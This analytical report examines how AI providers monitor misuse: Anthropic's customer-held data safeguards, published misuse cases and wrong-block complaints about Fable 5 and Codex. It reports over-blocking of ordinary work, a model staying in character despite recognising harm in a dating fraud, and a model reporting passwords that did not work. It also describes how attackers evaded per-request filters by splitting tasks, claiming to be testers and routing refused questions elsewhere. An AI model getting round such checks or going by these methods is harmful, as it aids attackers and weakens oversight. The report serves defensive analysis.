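Reviewers also lose the history they need when a customer has a zero-data-retention contract. Anthropic argues that scanning each request and then discarding it is not enough for its most capable models, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. It adds that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without a record of how the customer normally behaves.

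From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required organisations with zero data retention to let it keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. According to Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company admitted in a report that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success."

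Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in early September, after customers had objected, and opened a public beta on 23 November. Abdullahi describes how it works in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic transfers the prompts and answers to cloud storage that the customer controls and deletes its temporary copies. Automated monitoring then looks for patterns across requests and creates a Safety Case when it finds one. The case lists the category of harm, its status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives information about the case but not their text.

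The customer holds the encryption keys, but its staff can't read the safety records directly. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing the documentation, that these records are in a protected format and can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. A security team would presumably use the transcript IDs to find the conversations in its own logs. On Claude's own platform, coverage applies to requests through the main programming interface and does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or Claude Managed Agents sessions.

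This arrangement suits cases in which the customer is the victim. A bank has good reason to investigate a stolen key or an agent that breaks into an internal database, and its staff know what normal work looks like. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes monitoring for both deliberate misuse and agents that exceed their users' intentions.

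If the customer itself is the attacker, the person reviewing the flag may be the one who caused it. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert, so a dishonest customer cannot hide that a flag exists. However, the customer could call it a false alarm, and Anthropic could not read the transcript to check. Continued alerts could still make Anthropic suspicious. The safeguard therefore depends partly on which customers Anthropic deems eligible.

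EFS also makes it harder to use review to improve the real-time filters. Help Net Security reports that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and that Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers. Anthropic can learn from customers' verdicts that a type of flag is often wrong, but it can't read the conversations to find out why. Any precision figure it publishes for these customers will depend on the judgements of their own security teams, who may apply different standards.

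Monitoring can also miss an attack that is slow enough, and the novice that Anthropic worries about most could take months. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data and says that EFS customers must still keep it for 30 days. An attacker who needs 24 answers and asks for one every three days would take about ten weeks, but any 30-day period would contain only about ten of the requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not said how long a window its monitoring analyses, or argued that detection requires 30 days.

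OpenAI is working on a similar compromise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes tests of Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal but not the text. Customers can keep the data themselves or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customers control. Metz adds that OpenAI is testing a way to hide prompts and answers from the company while its technology processes them.

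### The privacy objection

Businesses objected to retention mainly because of their duties to other people. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not use the models because storing proprietary data with Anthropic would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Anthropic's milder account is that many firms found retention difficult because they would have to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage.

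Most of these firms accepted monitoring in principle, but Help Net Security observes that they objected to the reviewer. Many already monitor their own employees and have people who are allowed to read legal advice or drug-safety reports. EFS largely meets the objection, though the customer must staff the alert queue and pay for the storage. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, but these were mostly large companies, and a small firm may have nobody to investigate a Safety Case.

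Individual users complain instead that the provider keeps their conversations and that its employees may read them. Protos' hostile article *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* cites a report in The Verge that Anthropic passed a customer's messages to the police in September 2026. The customer faces a felony charge in Florida over written threats. People who know this can happen may avoid asking about violence, illness or crime even when they have a good reason to ask.

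Anthropic replies that self-assessment collects no additional data, since Claude has already processed the conversation. It also says that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. The first point answers a concern about data collection, but neither addresses who may read a conversation. Self-assessment attaches a verdict to conversations that would otherwise have gone unread among millions, and Business Today reports that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

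The developers' better argument is that some misuse is visible only over time. The experiments on decomposition support this, but they don't show how long a provider has to keep the data. Anthropic could test this by rerunning its monitoring on cases it has already confirmed, using only the last day of records, then the last week, then all 30 days. If a week of records revealed nearly as many cases as a month, there would be little reason to keep the other three weeks. The test would be biased towards short periods if investigators had found most of the cases soon after the misuse began, but it would give customers some evidence for the length of the retention period.

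Anthropic also allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until EFS was ready. It evidently considered the added risk acceptable for a few months. OpenAI agrees that it needs some context over time, but still offers zero retention to eligible customers on its most advanced models. Both companies are more willing to negotiate retention with a large firm they know than with a member of the public. Yet a member of the public may have more to fear from a mistaken report, and has no security team to review the flag first.

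## Case reports of misuse caught, missed or caught late

AI companies sometimes publish case reports of misuse they have found on their services. These reports describe how filters, reviewers and account bans performed against real people, some of whom caused harm before the company acted.

### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

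The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while the hackers chose targets and approved the most serious steps, such as using stolen passwords.

Real security testers make the same requests, so a filter that judged each request separately would have had to block many of those testers to stop this group. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, but does not specify which of its systems detected it. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests at several per second, which no person could do by hand.

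It also gives no start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the campaign ran before detection. It must have run for at least several days, because Claude kept track of operations across sessions that lasted that long. Individual break-ins could be much faster. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to copy and sort the contents of a database. The first victims might therefore have lost data even if Anthropic had noticed the campaign within a day.

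After detecting the campaign, the company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Some of the hackers' accounts may therefore have stayed active for days before anyone connected them to the campaign.

Claude's errors also hindered the hackers. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The small number of confirmed break-ins is therefore a poor measure of the safeguards, since some attacks may have failed for unrelated reasons.

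### Biology research under false locations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases involve biological research that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. The users had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude from certain countries.

| Subject of the research | What the blocking classifier did | Signs of concealment |
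|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked all the related requests | A platform that hid its users' locations and used a zero-data-retention service |
| Bird flu | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones | Rented American servers and an automatically generated username |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Did not block | A random email address and connections shared with banned accounts |
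| Venoms | Mostly did not block | Evasion of regional restrictions |
| Toxins | Mostly did not block | Evasion of regional restrictions and deliberately vague progress reports |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. Anthropic also investigated the request, because the content was worrying and the work was to take place at a military research institute. The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models, which Anthropic would not have found by blocking the request alone.

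Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised their location. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention, so Anthropic had few records to review.

The developer also built software that sent biology questions to models with looser safeguards. An automated test checked that questions Claude would normally refuse did not reach it. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. If the software worked as intended, Anthropic's classifier would have flagged fewer requests from the platform even though the research continued.

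The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic counts this as a success for its classifiers, and estimates that Claude mostly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis. That is reasonable if the estimate is right, but the classifiers limited the quality of the help without ending it.

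Reviewers may have little time to catch misuse. In the orthopoxvirus case, a customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifier let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, so reviewers would have learned little about any one customer from a flag on the account.

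Anthropic says its classifier let most of the venom and toxin research through by design. The company built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines. Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts for breaking its regional rules. These rules let a provider act without proving a scientist's intent, but they also shut out scientists who are doing nothing dangerous.

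Anthropic does not claim that any of the five groups intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as calling the situation "incredibly nuanced" and reports that the company erred on the side of caution. All five groups broke Anthropic's rules on access, but possibly none of them wanted a weapon.

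News coverage made the filters sound more effective than they were. An Associated Press story on Boston 25 News (2026) reported that Anthropic had "blocked" each malicious activity it identified, but in at least three of the biology cases, the classifier stopped little or nothing, and Anthropic closed accounts after Claude had already helped.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because this search selected activity by the users' institutions, it could find work that the classifier had missed, but not researchers who had hidden where they worked.

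### Weapons software, dating fraud and stolen keys

Some other operations in the September report got much further before Anthropic closed the accounts. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude at once to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group already had simulation tools that worked without Claude.

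A studio in China used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed that the users were paying for what they believed was human company. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Self-assessment, which Anthropic introduced two months later, might have turned some of that reasoning into flags.

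Thieves can also misuse an honest customer's access. Anthropic describes data thieves, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its risks, notes that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who own them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking at more than one request.

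The largest case by volume was an attempt to copy Claude. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models, and counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, at most about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI has warned of similar campaigns since early 2025, and Google published a threat tracker on them in 2026.

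### One customer and 100,000 incidents

In August 2026, Claude's self-assessments flagged more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to the one customer that Prothom Alo's article mentions. One person causing an incident every minute, day and night, would need 69 days to reach that number, so the customer probably used automation or ran a service with many users. If it ran a service, closing the account would cut off every user, including innocent ones, and the offenders could look for another app.

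Anthropic has matched uploaded images against known child sexual abuse images. It reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, according to its *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) gives a total of 859 reported images for the year to March 2025.

That figure can't be compared directly with the 100,000 incidents, because an incident may involve only text. The older method, image matching, cannot recognise a written description, so if most of the incidents were text, it would have missed them. The customer may also have been active before June, when Anthropic introduced self-assessment. Running the new method on older stored conversations would show how long the misuse had gone unnoticed.

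### When to tell the police

Companies have a standard route for reporting images of child abuse, but when a user writes about violence, the company has to decide whether the danger is serious enough to tell the police.

Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that in June 2025, OpenAI flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young resident of British Columbia, for what it called "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI says it found the account through efforts that include automated tools and human investigators, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy legal clinic, says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

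OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account and considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided against it. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Police alleged that she also injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

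OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to police if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). The school shooting came about eight months later, so OpenAI may have applied the rule correctly. If so, the problem was that the rule left out people who seem dangerous but have no immediate plan.

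CIPPIC reports that she continued to use ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. Closing an account without telling anyone can leave a dangerous person less closely watched, because the provider loses track of them until it links them to a new account.

By 26 February, OpenAI had said that under its changed rules the same messages would go to the police, and had promised further steps to address the Canadian government's concerns, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). A reposted news article, *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, quotes a company representative saying that OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today.

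A looser rule has drawbacks that this case does not show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 2,000 accounts with disturbing violent content in a year, and that four of the users will attack someone. If the company refers all 2,000, one referral in 500 concerns a future attacker. If it refers only the 50 who describe a definite plan, and one of them is a future attacker, precision is ten times higher, but the company misses the other three attackers.

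The better rule depends largely on what the police do with a referral. Checking whether someone owns a gun does that person little harm, whereas sending armed officers to the home of a teenager who writes violent fiction could get someone hurt. One unreported user became a killer, but setting the rule also requires examining the other accounts that OpenAI considered referring and did not, most of which probably belonged to people who never hurt anyone. A referral in June 2025 also might not have prevented the attack.

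OpenAI wrote both the old rule and the new one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are expected to make value judgements for a whole society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight", as Boston 25 News reports. He was talking about what counts as safe behaviour in general, but the criticism applies here too. A legislature could set the threshold instead, though a company's reviewers would still have to decide which conversations met it.

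### Contractors' conversations without filters

In some cases, the safeguards failed because they were not running. Anthropic's blocking classifiers, for example, were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude. Someone seeking a weapon could probably have been hired there as a red-teamer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 Risk Report that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

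After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as peaceful uses.

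Anthropic could run the search only because it still had the transcripts. The result is reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5's recall, since as far as the published account shows, staff did not read a sample of the unflagged conversations. Anthropic could use the red-teaming exercises to check that recall. It presumably knows which contractors it asked to seek dangerous information, so it could calculate what share of their successful attempts Sonnet 5 flagged.

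Contractors also got past the controls on which models they could use. In April 2026, after a tip from an outsider, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking by biology classifiers. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not found the problem in the weeks before the tip.

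The Next Web reports that Anthropic now considers other similar failures more likely. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", because it had not considered these platforms in its earlier assessment.

### Why cases don't add up to a detection rate

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the "most notable and novel" it has found, not as typical misuse. They show that detection is possible, but not how often it fails. Even a complete list of detected cases would not show this, because the total number of misusing accounts is unknown. For example, Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and investigators had identified them. Those accounts would be 90% of the total if 924 accounts were misusing Claude in this way, but 1% if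 83,200 were.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An AI company could try the same with two ways of finding misuse. If the first finds n₁ accounts, the second finds n₂, and m accounts are in both groups, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

As an invented example, suppose automated safeguards found 600 of the 832 accounts, investigators found 400, and both found 168. The estimated total would be about 1,430, so Anthropic would have caught 58%. The method works only if the two searches are independent. Investigators often start from an automated flag, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too small. The calculation also leaves out accounts that neither method can recognise, so the true detection rate could be far lower than 58%.

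Cases that come to light from outside are better evidence of what a company misses. Anthropic learned about the contractors' key from a tip, and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge exposed a referral decision that OpenAI had made in private. Cyberattacks also leave victims and traces that others can investigate. In July 2026, Microsoft described the methods used in an operation against hotel networks. Anthropic later linked that operation to Russian espionage carried out with Claude. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not necessarily its account of what Claude contributed. By contrast, a biology researcher who gets an answer from Claude may leave no evidence outside Anthropic's logs.

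The companies also have an interest in which cases they report. The case of the platform that used zero data retention supports Anthropic's argument for keeping customers' data, and the accusations against Alibaba concern a competitor. This doesn't make the cases false, and some of the disclosures, such as the contractor incidents, were embarrassing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that he had expected some mistakes at least that bad but had not expected the company to reveal all of them. He adds that his favourable view assumes the company has not left out the worst.

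Case reports would be more useful if companies gave the dates of the first known misuse, the first flag and the last ban. For the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic gives only an approximate date of detection and the length of the investigation that followed. The date of the first misuse would show how long the hackers had worked unnoticed, and publishing it a year later would probably tell them little new.

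## Users' reports of wrong blocks

Companies choose which misuse cases to publish but not which complaints their customers make. In 2026, users complained about wrong blocks after the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June. Both companies sent flagged requests to weaker models, so many of these users still got an answer, but not from the model they had chosen.

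### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of vetted partners can use with some safeguards lifted. When Anthropic launched both on 9 June, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model sooner, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

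Anthropic had made its rules for biology and chemistry much stricter. It had previously blocked a narrow set of questions related to weapons, but it now sent most requests in both subjects to Opus. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help design gene therapies or dangerous viruses.

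Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, and the system switched to Opus, a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. The block did the journalist very little harm, because Opus can explain what protein is. It would do much more harm to a scientist who wants help designing a new protein, because Fable 5 might be noticeably better at that task.

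The block on "What is protein?" may not have been a mistake by Anthropic's standards. The company later explained that it deliberately blocked almost everything in biology because narrowing the filter before launch would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A more accurate classifier would not have helped the journalist unless Anthropic also changed this policy.

A low average rate can hide a very high rate in one subject. If 4% of sessions concern biology and 95% of those trigger a fallback, the overall rate can still be below 5%. A 5% rate can also annoy many other users. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, 64% of users would have at least one within 20 sessions.

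### Weaker answers without notice

Fable 5 also had safeguards for requests about building frontier language models, and at first users could not tell when these were applied. According to the original system card, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Claude less effective instead of switching to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activations.

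Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, about 30% of their traffic would be affected. If they were large customers that produced 1% of all traffic, about 3% of their traffic would be affected, still a hundred times the average.

The plan drew immediate criticism. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". According to Fortune (2026), critics felt that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. In a post quoted in a follow-up Fortune article (2026), he argued that a company that wants to slow down AI development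 should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else have it.

Critics also worried about academic research, where a hidden intervention can do more damage than a refusal. Suppose a safety researcher wants to measure how well Fable 5 finds errors in code for training language models. She can report a refusal as a missing result, but if the system secretly weakens the model's answers, she may publish a score that is too low and lead others to underestimate the model.

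In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for gaps, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. It also said an invisible safeguard can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. The concern about probing is plausible, since attackers in the decomposition experiments described earlier did far better when they learned from whether each request got through. But users can't report a wrong intervention they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost complaints that might have shown its estimate of false positives was too low.

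Anthropic gave up the plan late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said that requests flagged by this safeguard would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. In its revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic still expects the safeguard to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected, but the new description doesn't give the share of traffic affected. Anthropic's reasoning was that a visible safeguard may have to be broader, so the change could have led to more wrong flags, although users would at least know about them.

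### Three months of adjustments

Anthropic changed the filters several times over the summer, first making one of them stricter.

| Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| New cyber classifier, July | More wrong flags in routine coding and debugging, with no figure |
| New biology classifier, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |

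The July change followed a much larger interruption. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

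Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags programmers more often. By the company's own account, the classifier inconvenienced those programmers while withholding almost nothing that attackers couldn't already get. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, so the comparison of models would be more convincing if an outside tester had made it.

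After the relaunch, Anthropic listed the security work that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The classifiers block penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development, even though security professionals do both every day. They are not supposed to block debugging, log analysis or taking malware apart to see how it works. Between these groups is lower-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked "a large fraction" as a safety margin.

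The list helps in interpreting complaints. If Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester, the classifier has followed its rules, and only a rule change or an exemption will help. If it blocks a programmer debugging a web page, the classifier has made an error that retraining might fix.

For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. An 85% drop in biology fallbacks could therefore leave professional researchers with no improvement. Suppose they accounted for 10 of every 100 fallbacks before the change, and all 10 remained among the 15 afterwards. Everyone else's fallbacks would have fallen from 90 to 5, or by 94%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless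 requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Anthropic's summary presents the 60% figure as a reduction in false positives, but part of it comes from a new rule that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Suppose there were 100 interventions before the change and 40 after it, and that 45 of the original 100 stopped searches that the new rule permits. The other interventions would then have fallen only from 55 to 40, or by 27%. Users who want to search for vulnerabilities benefit either way, but the 60% figure does not measure how much better the classifier became at recognising harmless work.

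Both percentages are also relative, so without the earlier number of interventions per session, a security professional cannot tell whether a 60% reduction leaves one intervention a week or one an hour.

The same announcement gives an indirect measure of how much the filters lower performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with lighter safeguards, scored 60.9%. An Opus model took over whenever the safeguards intervened. Those interventions probably caused most of the gap of about five points, though some of it could be chance. Some of the interventions may have been on tasks that Anthropic meant to block, so the gap reflects the effect of the whole policy, not only of wrong blocks.

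### OpenAI's rerouting of programmers

OpenAI had a similar problem four months before Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it used classifiers to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that the checks initially applied to accounts, so a programmer could lose the newer model for harmless tasks because an earlier task had looked suspicious.

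In *Ask HN* (2026), a 12 February post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user reported that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user switched on detailed logs, which showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. Rerouting later returned even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. The logs are good evidence that OpenAI switched the model, but the post does not describe the user's work, so it gives little idea of whether the flag was wrong.

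OpenAI planned to notify users when it switched them to a weaker model, but when its documentation was written, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice. The company expected to add notices elsewhere within days. Until then, many users had no easy way to tell that they had been switched.

The cause and scale of the wrong flags are less certain. In a Hacker News thread that usefulposter started, one other commenter wrote that a bug had led OpenAI to wrongly flag users, and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. OpenAI's documentation mentions no bug and gives no figure, stating only that OpenAI expected "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected. On OpenAI's own forum, a user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained that false cybersecurity triggers locked people out until they proved their identity.

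Even if a bug caused some of the February flags, wrong flags in Codex had other causes too, because complaints continued after it. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected reports from programmers who had been working on login systems, network protocols, browser cookies and the optimisation of machine-learning models. One was tidying up a user interface and had asked nothing about security. Vaughan suggests that login code resembles password theft and that handling cookies resembles data theft, which is plausible but is his own inference. In July, Vaughan (2026) described cases in which Codex hid the response entirely.

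Vaughan also suggests that programmers state in their project files that the work is defensive, and begin each request by explaining its legitimate purpose. This takes an honest programmer a few minutes, but an attacker can make the same claims. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was testing defences. If Vaughan's advice works reliably, the classifier gives such claims too much weight.

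### What the remedies cost

OpenAI and Anthropic use several remedies for wrong blocks, and each one costs both the user and the developer something.

| Remedy | Cost to the user | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible notice | An interruption | Attackers learn which requests trigger the filter |
| Fallback | A weaker answer | Running and maintaining a second model |
| Appeal | Time, and a wait without the stronger model | Staff to read and judge conversations |
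| Vetted access | Identity checks or paperwork, and possible rejection | Vetting, and the risk of a dishonest or stolen account |

Of these, a notice takes the least effort for the user, and it makes the others possible, since nobody appeals against a block they don't know about. It helps attackers, but they can often work out without one that a filter has stopped them. An honest user who gets no notice may spend hours looking for a fault in their own work.

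In Anthropic's own apps, Opus takes over automatically when a request is blocked. Companies that build apps on these models have to set up this fallback themselves, because the API by default only blocks the request and returns a reason. If a small firm doesn't set it up, its customers may see an error.

OpenAI lets Codex users report a wrong flag with the "/feedback" command, but this falls short of an appeal. In one case that Vaughan quotes, OpenAI thanked the user and said the report would help tune the classifier. That may help other users later, but it doesn't immediately restore the user's access to the stronger model.

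A proper appeal requires a person to decide the case. Suppose a service has a million sessions a day, 5% of them trigger a fallback, and one affected user in 50 appeals. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 appeals would take about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 reviewers. Most of the users would have settled for the weaker answer or gone elsewhere before getting a decision. Appeals make more sense when the provider restricts a whole account, because a wrong decision could hold up someone's work for much longer than one block. For example, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access to its cyber models while the company reviews suspicious activity.

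Vetted access helps people whose legitimate work will keep triggering the filter. In 2025, Anthropic vetted users by hand for exemptions from its weapons classifiers, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. It has since set up a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. But in September 2026, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and the life-sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic's later announcement, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists several models that security teams can apply for, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

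OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber starts with an identity check, which individuals complete on a website. Companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need more access can apply to an invitation-only programme, and in April OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security tasks. An identity check is quicker than a review of someone's organisation and is open to people who work alone. But it confirms only who the user is, so a criminal with valid identification can pass it.

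OpenAI says it wants very few users to need the programme. That is the right goal, because a programmer flagged while tidying up a user interface should not have to provide identity documents to use a product they already pay for.

### Defenders and weaker models

Security professionals have a stronger objection than inconvenience, because they need to find the holes in their systems before attackers do. If the best model refuses to help, they may have to use a weaker one, or an open-weight model with no filters, while attackers use whatever works. Vaughan recommends GPT-5.4-mini for security reviews because it is less likely to trigger rerouting, though he acknowledges that it is less capable. His advice shows that filters give defenders a reason to switch models, but it doesn't show how many of them switch.

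Anthropic's main reply is that its newest models can do things that earlier ones could not. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model expert and Mythos 5 on protecting crops from an imagined engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. The exercise had only six teams, and the time saved was estimated, not measured. Still, if a model can make up for missing expertise in protecting crops, it might also do so for someone planning to attack them.

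Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. That uncertainty is a good reason to restrict research biology, but it supports restricting debugging only to the extent that a safety margin around dangerous requests catches more disguised ones.

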